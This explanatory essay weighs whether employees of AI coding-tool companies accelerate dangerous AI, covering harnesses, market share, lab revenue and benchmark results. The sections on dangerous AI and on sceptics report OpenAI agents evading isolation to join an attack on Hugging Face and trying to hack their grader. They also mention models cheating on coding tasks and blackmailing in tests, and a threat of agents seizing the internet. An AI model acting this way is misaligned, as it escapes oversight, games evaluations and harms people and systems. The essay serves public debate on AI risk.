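# Should employees of AI coding-tool companies worry about speeding up dangerous AI?

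## What do AI coding-tool companies do, and why would their staff worry?

AI coding tools are programs that write, change and test software from instructions in ordinary language. Some people who build them think AI may become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and wonder whether their work brings that closer. The answer depends on how their work could affect the frontier labs, the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general AI models.

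### Models, harnesses and coding agents

Every current tool of this kind relies on a large language model, or "model" for short, which is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. On its own, a model can only produce text, so it can suggest a command but not run it.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, context and instructions. Sebastian Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* compares the model to an engine and describes the harness as the layer that gets more out of it. A model and harness running together in a loop form a coding agent, which edits files, runs commands and tests code over many steps with little human input. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests", and the agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant files, edits them,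 and runs the tests again. The harness feeds the result of each step back to the model, which uses it to produce its next output.

Much of the engineering at a coding-tool company goes into this outer layer and doesn't involve training a model. Raschka built a small agent to show the parts. His harness collects facts about the project before work starts and arranges them so the model doesn't have to reprocess the same text every turn. When the model generates a tool call, the harness checks that the tool exists, the call is well formed, the file is inside the project, and the user has given any required approval. It also shortens old output before it crowds out the task, keeps a record of the session, and gives limited subtasks to other agents.

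A harness can still change what the model achieves. Raschka thinks the leading models of early 2026 had very similar abilities without a harness, so the harness often made the difference. He suspects that GLM-5, a model anyone can download, would do about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in a similar harness, though he calls this speculative. He also notes that extra training to fit a model to its harness usually helps. If he is even roughly right, an engineer who has never trained a model can make AI systems more capable, which weakens the defence "I only build the product".

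### Who makes them

Independent coding-tool companies make most of their money by selling these tools. Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, is a large one, with annualized revenue of $492 million by its own figures, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation*. It works with models from several labs and has also released one of its own. Other companies make tools for people who can barely program. Mynavi News' *2026年注目のAIコーディングツールTOP5、総合1位はClaude Code* (2026), a Japanese summary of a product ranking, lists Lovable, Bolt.new and Replit Agent among the tools that build a whole application from a description. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, was the best-known independent product until SpaceX bought its maker.

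Large software firms sell coding tools alongside many other products. Microsoft owns GitHub, whose Copilot began by suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed. Copilot can now examine a codebase, plan a change, make it in a separate copy and submit it for review, according to Mynavi News.

Some coding tools are made by the frontier labs themselves, including Claude Code at Anthropic, Codex at OpenAI, and Antigravity at Google. People who build these tools work for companies that train frontier models, and those companies get both the revenue and the lessons from their work. Engineers at Replit or Cognition have a less direct connection to frontier training, so the argument for worrying takes more steps.

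The labs' own products have recently taken much of the market. The software firm JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 about the tools they used at work (*AI Coding Agents*, 2026).

| Tool | Maker | Developers using it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic (frontier lab) | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft (large software firm) | 21% |
| Codex | OpenAI (frontier lab) | 16% |
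| Cursor | Cursor (coding-tool company, now under SpaceX) | 12% |
| JetBrains AI and Junie | JetBrains (software firm) | about 9% |
| OpenCode | open-source project | 7% |
| Antigravity | Google (frontier lab) | 6% |

In January 2026, Claude Code and Cursor were each at 18 percent, and Codex was at 3 percent. JetBrains competes in this market, which is a reason to treat its figures with some caution, though they hardly favor its own products.

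### What "dangerous AI" means

"Dangerous AI" here means systems that could cause a catastrophe, either because people use them to do harm on a very large scale or because the systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody manages to stop them. The worry is about more capable successors to today's coding assistants, not the assistants themselves. There are early signs of what loss of control might look like. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was far from a catastrophe, but it was not part of the tasks OpenAI had set the agents.

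### The chain from a coding tool to a catastrophe

The worry is that better coding tools speed up AI research, which leaves less time to make AI safe. For an individual employee, the argument has five steps.

1. The employee makes a coding tool better than it would otherwise have been.
2. The improvement reaches the people who develop frontier models.
3. Their research goes faster.
4. AI systems of a given capability therefore exist at an earlier date. This is what "acceleration" means.
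5. People have less time to reduce the risks before those systems arrive, and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

The last link comes from an argument about the labs themselves. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023) gives as the main reason against working at one that a person might raise the risk of catastrophe, either by cutting the time available to reduce it or by helping to build the dangerous system directly. The second concern mostly doesn't apply to staff at a coding-tool company, and the first applies only if links one to four hold.

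Any of these links might not hold. Another engineer might have made the same improvement a month later, in which case the employee's counterfactual impact (the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise) is much smaller than the work itself suggests. The labs have their own coding tools and may never use the company's product. The company's influence would then have to come through the fees it pays labs for their models, techniques that labs copy from it, the competition it gives them, or models that it trains itself. Programming may also be a modest part of AI research, so a large uplift in coding (the factor by which AI tools speed up a kind of work) would produce only a small uplift in research. And people who agree on the links up to the fourth still disagree about whether it is worse for dangerous AI to arrive earlier.

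### Where people have argued about it

A good early record of the question is the 2022 thread *Will working here advance AGI?* on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Developers who did not want to speed up dangerous AI by accident often talked to the thread's creator, who could not tell them which employers to avoid. The creator invited others to judge one company at a time.

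One commenter ranked jobs by harm. Capabilities work at a lab such as OpenAI or DeepMind was the worst, though the commenter exempted teams there that did genuine alignment research, meaning work on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Pioneering machine-learning research at a general company such as Facebook came next, followed by work on machine-learning chips and on general tools such as PyTorch, a framework researchers use to build neural networks. Making money for the parent companies, Facebook, Microsoft and Google, was "somewhere deep below", along with some kinds of general computer engineering. The commenter thought that people in ordinary work beyond that who gave a reasonable fraction of their income to charity or to alignment were probably doing more good than harm.

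Coding agents aren't on this list because they barely existed when it was written. In 2022, someone working on a code-completion product would probably have ranked near the bottom, with the general engineers. An agent that researchers use to write and run their experiments looks more like PyTorch, so the same job title may now rank higher. It's hard to say how much that matters, because the commenter ranked the roles without saying how far apart they were. The only numerical comparison in the thread is a participant's guess, made without a calculation, about Next Silicon, which makes supercomputer chips not optimized for neural networks. The participant guessed that forty people going to work there would be less risky than one person going into AI capability research.

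The sharpest disagreement was over work only indirectly connected to the labs. One commenter advised people to avoid contributing to anything AI needs, even compilers and version-control software, unless this would put them at a significant disadvantage. The commenter thought someone who had already spent three years on compilers should carry on, because people who worry about AI are more useful to the world with a good income. Someone else called that a cop-out unless part of the income went to alignment research or AI governance, but thought even one percent would probably be enough for work as indirect as compilers.

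Another participant also started from the fact that many kinds of work contribute to AI, but reached the opposite conclusion. This participant argued that nobody can know whether compilers, hardware or something else will make AI dangerous, so one person who abstains achieves almost nothing and gives up most of a career in technology. On this view, it is better to work wherever one can learn the most about machine learning, and use the skill for safety. The reply was that a capable recruit at an AI coding-tool company is fairly certain to speed up unsafe AI, and that there are safer places to learn. The two sides disagree about what a person should do about a contribution that is real but tiny and shared with millions of others. Facts about coding tools can establish how small that contribution is, but not what a person should do about it.

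The thread is weak evidence. It collects opinions from people who had mostly made up their minds about AI risk, and one of them warned that people there risked more by defending a company than by condemning it, which could produce a false consensus. Another pointed out that judging an employer requires some model of how AGI comes about, which few commenters gave.

In *Is it ethical to work in AI "content evaluation"?* (2025), a recent computer-science graduate who did paid tasks to improve language models expressed the same uncertainty. The graduate could not picture concretely how the work influenced later, far more powerful AI, and was unsure how much refining models' coding abilities accelerates anything. By 2026 some users of the tools were uneasy too, such as the engineer at a road-construction software firm who asked *Am I the baddie?* after automating much of his team's programming.

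80,000 Hours has a more considered answer, which suggests that coding-tool employees have less reason to worry. Its impression is that scaling up models, which means training larger ones with more computing power and more data, contributes most to acceleration, though better algorithms and data may also contribute substantially. It says that work done after training, such as fine-tuning a model or building applications on it, is generally thought less likely to accelerate progress directly, because the next generation of models will depend more on scale, data and algorithms. However, it adds that good products attract investment, which can pay for faster fundamental progress. 80,000 Hours drew on surveys of people it regards as having expertise, so its answer is informed judgement rather than measurement.

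That judgement also predates Anthropic's release of Claude Code. 80,000 Hours published the review in June 2023 and substantially updated it in August 2024. By mid-2026, 90 percent of the professional developers JetBrains surveyed used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68 percent used them daily. According to The Decoder, Cognition claims that Devin wrote 89 percent of the company's own code in May 2026, up from 13 percent the previous December.

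Coding tools have therefore become unusual among AI applications. An AI product for insurance claims can speed up AI development by earning money, which the qualification about investment covers. A coding agent can also help engineers write the training software, prepare the data and test new algorithms, the work to which 80,000 Hours attributes most of the progress. A share of code doesn't measure speed, and Cognition's figure describes a tool company, not a lab. Still, the distinction between building models and building applications matters less here than it did in 2024.

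80,000 Hours lists companies that build AI products, and perhaps do some research, among the places to work instead of a frontier lab. But it recommends only those that "aren't causing the world to make progress toward transformative AI". Worried employees at a company that makes coding agents don't know whether it meets that condition, so they can't treat the recommendation as clearance.

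## Is speeding up AI development harmful?

The worry about coding tools depends on the claim that a catastrophe becomes more likely if powerful AI arrives sooner. If that is false, coding-tool employees do no harm by speeding up frontier research, however much they speed it up. The claim is more convincing in late 2026 than it was a few years earlier. But nobody has measured how much the risk grows if powerful AI arrives a month sooner, and some people who have thought hard about the question want faster progress.

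### Why lost time could matter

Making AI safe takes research, testing, laws and institutions, and some of that work takes years however fast AI improves. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions on jobs that advance AI, gave an example with made-up numbers. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has 5 years between the first AGI and a catastrophe. Those 5 years are enough to solve half the problem. If work before and after AGI adds up, the other half takes 10 years of work before AGI. If AGI arrives sooner than that, each lost year leaves another 5% of the problem unsolved.

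The most prominent recent call to slow down came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he asked the labs to improve their models more slowly and gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. Amodei thinks that a group of agents with greater abilities and similar faults could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. According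 to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they could also use it for testing, better-run operations and research into what happens inside models.

Slower AI development would also give governments more time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

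Amodei doesn't estimate how much the risk would fall. He also has less to lose from his proposal than it first appears, because a slowdown that binds every lab would leave Anthropic in about the same position among its rivals. In a follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects a pause and concedes that a leading company "accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) while setting a standard of care he considers woefully inadequate.

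Others think a year or two is too little. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that many years of slowdown are necessary and wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project also modelled how much delay particular measures would cause. In their model, barring a lab from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. Postponing a training run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that even a whole lab has trouble delaying these milestones by much.

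*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 forum essay, takes a stricter view. It argues that anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AGI above 10 percent should consider speeding up public progress obviously bad, and should demand overwhelming evidence for any exception. Because money and prestige reward work on capabilities, it says, people will find arguments for that work more easily than arguments against it. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind and in academia had felt the opposite pressure, towards safety. But the essay's description probably fits coding-tool companies better than the commenter's does, because employees with salaries and shares there have a financial reason to conclude that acceleration is harmless.

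### Would delay make later progress more abrupt?

An overhang is unused potential that somebody could suddenly exploit. If labs stopped training larger models for several years while factories kept making chips, whoever resumed training could use far more computing power than before. Capabilities might then jump faster than researchers or governments could respond. On this view, steady progress is safer than a delay followed by a sudden jump.

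The same can happen with abilities that existing models have but nobody has drawn out. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, warned that holding back a technique for making models more useful would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, so progress would be slower at first and more abrupt once they noticed. A contributor to *Anonymous advice* similarly argued that if labs spend more on training now, their spending has less room to rise sharply near AGI, and the world has more time with models that are almost that capable.

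This argument could count in favor of coding-tool companies. A better harness shows the public and governments what existing models can do.

The best reply is that using up an overhang also speeds up progress. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. For a few years the trick was little known outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-based game. Once it became public, labs trained models to reason this way, and the models' abilities improved significantly. Critics in the comments pointed out that Christiano never denied this downside. He thought there was also a benefit, so someone has to compare the two.

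Another commenter suggested that the benefit would clearly outweigh the harm under two conditions. It must be almost certain that somebody would use up the overhang later anyway, and using it up early must not lead to further progress, for example by attracting investment or giving researchers new ideas. Coding agents do badly on the second condition, because they attract a lot of investment and researchers can use them to build the next models. Unused chips matter to a government considering a long pause, but one engineer who turns down a job doesn't leave years of computing power idle.

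### What would people alive today gain?

Some people want faster AI progress because they expect AI to save lives. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) expects it to bring faster medical advances and much greater prosperity to billions of people. He co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy.

Barnett is answering an older argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reasoned that the future could hold more than 10^23 human lives, so even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress. Barnett replies that AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably go on to build a civilization of their own. Barnett therefore counts the loss as the eight billion people alive today and weighs it against the lives that AI might save. Barnett estimates that a one-year delay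 would clearly be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but that a ten-year delay would not be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by only one point.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 percent of everyone alive. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, delaying it by a year would save more lives than it lost if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This estimate leaves out prosperity, which favors speed, and future generations, which favor caution. Barnett's conclusion therefore rests mostly on his beliefs that the risk is very low and that delay would barely reduce it. Elsewhere, he calls acceleration morally acceptable only alongside adequate safety measures.

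Bostrom's recent paper considers only the interests of people alive today. In his simplest model, they have 40 more years to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence can stop ageing. Launching it immediately would give them a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40. This limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence extended the average only from 40 years to 60, the limit in this model would be 33 percent.

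When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, he finds that the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years, unless the risk is already low. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he said that its moral view was not the one he would endorse all things considered. A critic there objected that the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem.

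Mechanize has drawn harsher criticism. Its founders argued in a 2025 post that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Luke Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, summarized the message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them", and replied that people can choose to develop some technologies ahead of others. Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, called Mechanize's post an example of smart people doing evil things and finding clever justifications. His more useful objection was that humanity may become better at coordinating and so gain more control over what it builds. Even if Mechanize is right about which technologies will arrive, whether it is better for them to arrive sooner is a separate question.

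### Are current systems heading for catastrophe?

If today's methods don't lead to dangerous AI, speeding them up does little harm. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, make this case in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligence would kill everyone. They object that the book makes no testable predictions about present systems. The book lists cases of models cheating on coding tasks or resorting to blackmail in tests, but the founders consider these failings rare and recognizably human. They expect AI to become safer the way cars and planes did, as developers release a version, see what goes wrong and fix it.

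Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this stops working once a system is powerful enough to resist correction, so engineers get only one try. Barnett and his colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp threshold. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range where people can still correct mistakes. In January 2026 Barnett added that he saw no evidence that models were only pretending to behave well.

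Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt: people have often expected technology to destroy civilization, and it hasn't. But the article also says that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning, so this record justifies little more than initial scepticism.

These sceptics all wrote before the Hugging Face attack. Barnett and his colleagues had said the most plausible risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. In July, according to Amodei, the agents tried to hack into the program that graded them. That looks like a much larger case of a problem the sceptics already accept. The attack doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, and OpenAI had a chance to learn from it before anything worse happened, much as Mechanize's founders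 would expect.

But learning from each version takes time. A commenter on Barnett's essay asked why someone who believes that society adapts to technology as it spreads would want faster change. The question is harder to answer now that AI helps build the next model and may shorten the gap between versions. The sceptics' argument about learning by experience supports continued development at a pace that leaves time to fix mistakes.

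### Does it matter when the time is lost?

Even people who worry about AI risk have given conflicting advice. Before mid-2023, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce the risk should take a job that advances AI, and 11 replied. One said the main effect of such work was to hasten the destruction of everything, and another called the usual excuses for it "extremely irresponsible". But a third thought people worried too much about speeding up AI, because one engineer's effect is usually small. Someone else noted that faster progress might leave fewer companies building AGI at the critical time. The survey is weak evidence, because 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask, only half answered, and AI has changed a lot since. The most useful part now is one contributor's remark that shortening timelines "today" did little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being better prepared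 near the critical period.

Suppose AI passes through an early stage with weak models and a late stage with models close to the dangerous level. Speeding up the early stage by a day makes everything arrive a day sooner but leaves the late stage as long as before, so safety researchers lose a day with weak models. If the late stage is sped up by a day instead, they lose a day with the models they could learn the most from.

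Amodei reasons this way when he says that slowing down made little sense in 2023. He thinks trying to align models that weak would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom similarly assumes in his model that safety improves at a moderate rate before AGI, very quickly for some weeks or months once researchers can study the real system, still fast for about another year, and then more slowly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely.

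One objection is that some preparation takes a certain amount of time, however good the models are. Legislators, new researchers and people working on slow theoretical problems lose a day of preparation for each day that dangerous AI arrives sooner, whichever stage of development was sped up. The other objection is that early progress builds on itself, so a small advance now could bring dangerous AI forward by much more than it seems to.

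A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* showed that under ordinary exponential growth, an early advance brings danger forward no more than a late one of the same size. If capability C grows in proportion to itself, so that dC/dt = kC, an advance that multiplies C by 1 + ε brings every later threshold forward by ln(1 + ε)/k, whenever it happens. Nobody knows what growth curve AI follows, and another commenter thought that early advances might count for more if growth were hyperbolic. They would in a simple version where growth is proportional to C². A one percent advance would then remove about one percent of the time remaining, which is about 36 days when the danger is ten years away and about 4 days when it is one year away.

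If Amodei is right, late 2026 is already in the stage when losing a day matters a lot. Coding agents help speed up this stage, so an argument about timing that might have reassured a coding-tool employee in 2022 now gives them more reason to worry. The argument is still reassuring for someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away.

### What each view means for a coding-tool employee

Someone who agrees with Amodei or Lifland should count any help that reaches the labs as a real downside of the job, but that alone isn't a reason to quit. One person who replied to 80,000 Hours thought that speeding up AI was bad, all else equal, but that skills or influence gained in a job could easily outweigh one engineer's small contribution. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* would require such benefits to be overwhelming.

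Under the overhang argument, the kind of product matters. An engineer who helps beginners build simple applications can show many people what current models can do while giving AI researchers little help. The argument justifies tuning an agent for large machine-learning projects less well, because that work may also speed up the next generation of models.

For an employee who agrees with Barnett, speeding up AI is a benefit of the job. But someone who accepts his way of comparing lives and thinks an extra year would cut extinction risk by two percentage points should want slower progress. Someone who is confident that current methods lead nowhere dangerous has no reason to worry about speed, though the events of July are a reason to be less confident.

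Employees who can't decide whom to believe still have some reason for caution. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an extra year would cut the risk by ten percentage points, and a nine-in-ten chance that it would do nothing. The expected reduction is one point, which is more than the 0.8 points needed to break even.

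## What do coding-tool companies give frontier labs in money, methods and competition?

A coding-tool company can help the frontier labs even if nobody at a lab uses its product. It pays them large sums for their models, but much of that money would probably have reached the labs anyway. A better harness can greatly improve what a model achieves, though rivals can copy it quickly. Competition may have had the largest effect, but that effect is the hardest to prove.

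### Money for training

An agent such as Cursor's usually calls a model many times to finish a task. If the model belongs to a lab, the tool company typically pays the lab for each token, a small unit of text the model reads or writes. The lab spends part of that money running the model and can spend the rest training the next one.

The best figures are for Anthropic. In *Claude Code vs. Cursor*, Asplund estimated that the company's annualized revenue (its current pace of sales projected over a year) reached $1.4 billion in March 2025, helped by a surge in use through Cursor, Bolt.new and v0, another tool that builds applications. By that summer, Cursor and GitHub Copilot brought in about $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annualized revenue, or about 30 percent, according to unnamed sources in VentureBeat's *Anthropic revenue tied to two customers as AI pricing war threatens margins*.

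Anthropic made its own figures public in October 2026, when it filed a prospectus to sell shares on the stock market. Two customers, which Anthropic didn't name, each provided 12 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Some investors had guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 程 (2026) notes in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*. The amounts fit the earlier report well, but the names are still unconfirmed.

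The table shows these payments beside Anthropic's total revenue. The revenue figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and the third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion comes from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The dollar amounts in the last two rows of the right-hand column are calculated from the percentages.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Income from its largest customers |
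|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | $4 billion, annualized | about $1.2 billion from Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to unnamed sources |
| All of 2025 | $4.59 billion | about $1.1 billion from two unnamed customers |
| January to September 2026 | about $33.1 billion | about $8.3 billion from five unnamed customers |

No customer provided more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But 10 percent of that revenue is $3.3 billion, so a coding-tool company could still have paid Anthropic much more than in 2025.

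Cursor's finances suggest an upper limit on its share of Anthropic's revenue. Cursor's annualized revenue was $3 billion at the end of April 2026, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to catch OpenAI and Anthropic*. Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts its gross margin at about minus 20 percent, which means Cursor spent about $1.20 serving customers for every dollar they paid. If both figures are right, those costs ran at about $3.6 billion a year. If all of that had gone to Anthropic, it would have made up about 8 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue that spring. The real share must be lower, since Cursor also bought models from OpenAI and ran some of its own. The negative margin also means that Cursor was paying its suppliers with investors' money as well as customers' money.

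OpenAI has postponed its stock-market listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so it has no comparable prospectus. The Anthropic percentages may not apply to OpenAI, which also earns money from a very popular chatbot.

### How much training does the money pay for?

Even in 2025, Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, so it spent about $12.65 billion. Its two largest customers covered roughly 9 percent of that spending, and investors and lenders had to cover most of the rest.

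Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion in cash. Its total revenue from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026 was only about $21 billion. A lab with that much cash is unlikely to cancel a training run because one tool company buys less from it.

Revenue still matters for how fast Anthropic can grow. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that its contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total up to $807 billion. Anthropic can cancel some of them, but its current savings wouldn't come close to paying for them all, so it needs customers to keep spending more or investors to believe that they will.

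The tool companies' early payments may therefore have been their most important. Cursor and Copilot seem to have shown that businesses would pay a lot for a model that could program, at a time when Anthropic was much smaller and needed outside money to keep going. This plausibly helped Anthropic raise its later billions, but that is conjecture, because no one has estimated how much less investors would have given without those two customers.

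### Would the labs have got the money anyway?

A tool company adds less to the labs' income than it pays them. If Cursor had never existed, many of its users would have bought Copilot, Claude Code or another tool that runs on the same models. The labs gain income only from customers who would otherwise have paid them less or nothing.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a tool company pays the labs $100 million a year. If the company didn't exist, its users would choose other products that bring the labs $80 million, so the company adds $20 million to the labs' income. If the labs spend half of that on running the models, $10 million remains for training.

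Nobody has measured the real proportion, but in 2026 it is probably small for tools aimed at professional programmers. In the JetBrains survey, Claude Code gained ground during 2026 while Cursor lost it. The survey doesn't follow individuals, but it suggests that a professional who stopped using an independent tool would often end up paying a lab directly. Direct customers can be worth more to the lab, because it doesn't have to leave another company a profit.

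Of the money that labs receive through tools for beginners, a larger share may be money they wouldn't otherwise get. A shop owner who builds a booking system with Lovable, for example, might never have installed Claude Code. This complicates the idea that products for beginners are harmless.

A tool company can also reduce the labs' income by sending requests to cheaper models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* describes this at Vercel, a developer platform that routes requests to many models. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, processed 13 percent of the text there in April 2026 and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform. Customers were apparently sending a lot of work to cheaper models while still paying Anthropic's higher prices for the rest.

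An engineer who builds such routing well may therefore reduce the money going to the labs, but by less than the amount of diverted text suggests. Lower costs also encourage people to use agents more. A Morningstar analyst quoted by TechCentral.ie thinks that even a 90 percent price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI if use kept growing at its current pace. And some open models come from companies that are trying to catch up with the frontier labs, such as Moonshot in China, so a tool company that pays Moonshot instead of Anthropic has changed which developer it supports. Tool companies can also train their own models, which changes the assessment again.

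### What a better harness can do

The clearest recent evidence that a harness matters comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games, but most models did very badly when the benchmark appeared.

Two OpenAI engineers investigated why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol was doing so poorly on ARC-AGI-3. They found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

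The engineers changed the harness in two ways, without retraining the model. They kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and they summarized old material instead of deleting it, a method called "compaction". The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 percent to 38.3 percent, and it generated about one-sixth as much text.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, later tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the context management OpenAI designed for its own models. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

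The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that hardly affects the comparison. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

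These results don't mean that coding-tool companies can add nearly 40 points to any model's performance, because ARC Prize deliberately keeps its Standard harness minimal so that people can compare models fairly, and nobody would sell a coding product that discarded the model's reasoning. New models also matter a great deal. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra scored about 55 points higher.

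### Do commercial harnesses beat simple ones?

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) is closer to the work of a coding-tool company. It compares those two commercial harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is defined as the time a skilled person would need.

One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another, Triframe, has one copy of the model give advice, several suggest actions and others rate the suggestions, and then carries out the highest-rated one. METR ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. To see how much chance could explain, it drew repeated random samples from the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples, and Codex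 beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR also found that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user, and that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept to a poor plan until the last step and then submitted the result. Some of these failures occur because the products are designed for a person to check the work from time to time, and METR's tasks run without one. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens, its time horizon barely changed.

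*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* takes the opposite view. It credits much of the recent improvement in real-world ability to Claude Code and Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing models inside them. A reply under the essay pointed out that METR had tested both. The essay could still be right about ordinary use, because a programmer who can interrupt an agent, correct its plan and approve its changes may get a lot more from a polished product than METR's tests can detect.

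The ARC Prize and METR results are consistent if most of a harness's benefit comes from a few basics. A harness that loses the model's reasoning can severely hurt its performance. Once a harness keeps the right information and provides suitable tools, further refinement seems to add much less, at least on tasks that run without a person. For such tasks, METR's finding weakens the case for Raschka's view that the harness often makes the difference. However, METR tested two models from 2025, and its results may not hold for newer ones.

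### How quickly do methods spread?

OpenAI published its two changes on July 29, 2026 and recommended them to every developer who uses its models. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results with similar context management alongside its standard scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* then reported an almost perfect score for Anthropic's Opus 5 in an open-source harness, compared with 30.16 percent on the official leaderboard. Strands Agents measured this itself, so the number is less reliable than ARC Prize's, but it suggests that when one company gets a large gain from a harness, others can soon get one too.

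Fast copying reduces the credit or blame that any one company deserves. Suppose an engineer finds a way for agents to finish the same work in 5 percent less time, and other companies would have found it two months later. If everyone copies the idea at once, the engineer has given the industry only two months of that saving. How soon someone else would have found the improvement therefore matters more than how impressive it looks.

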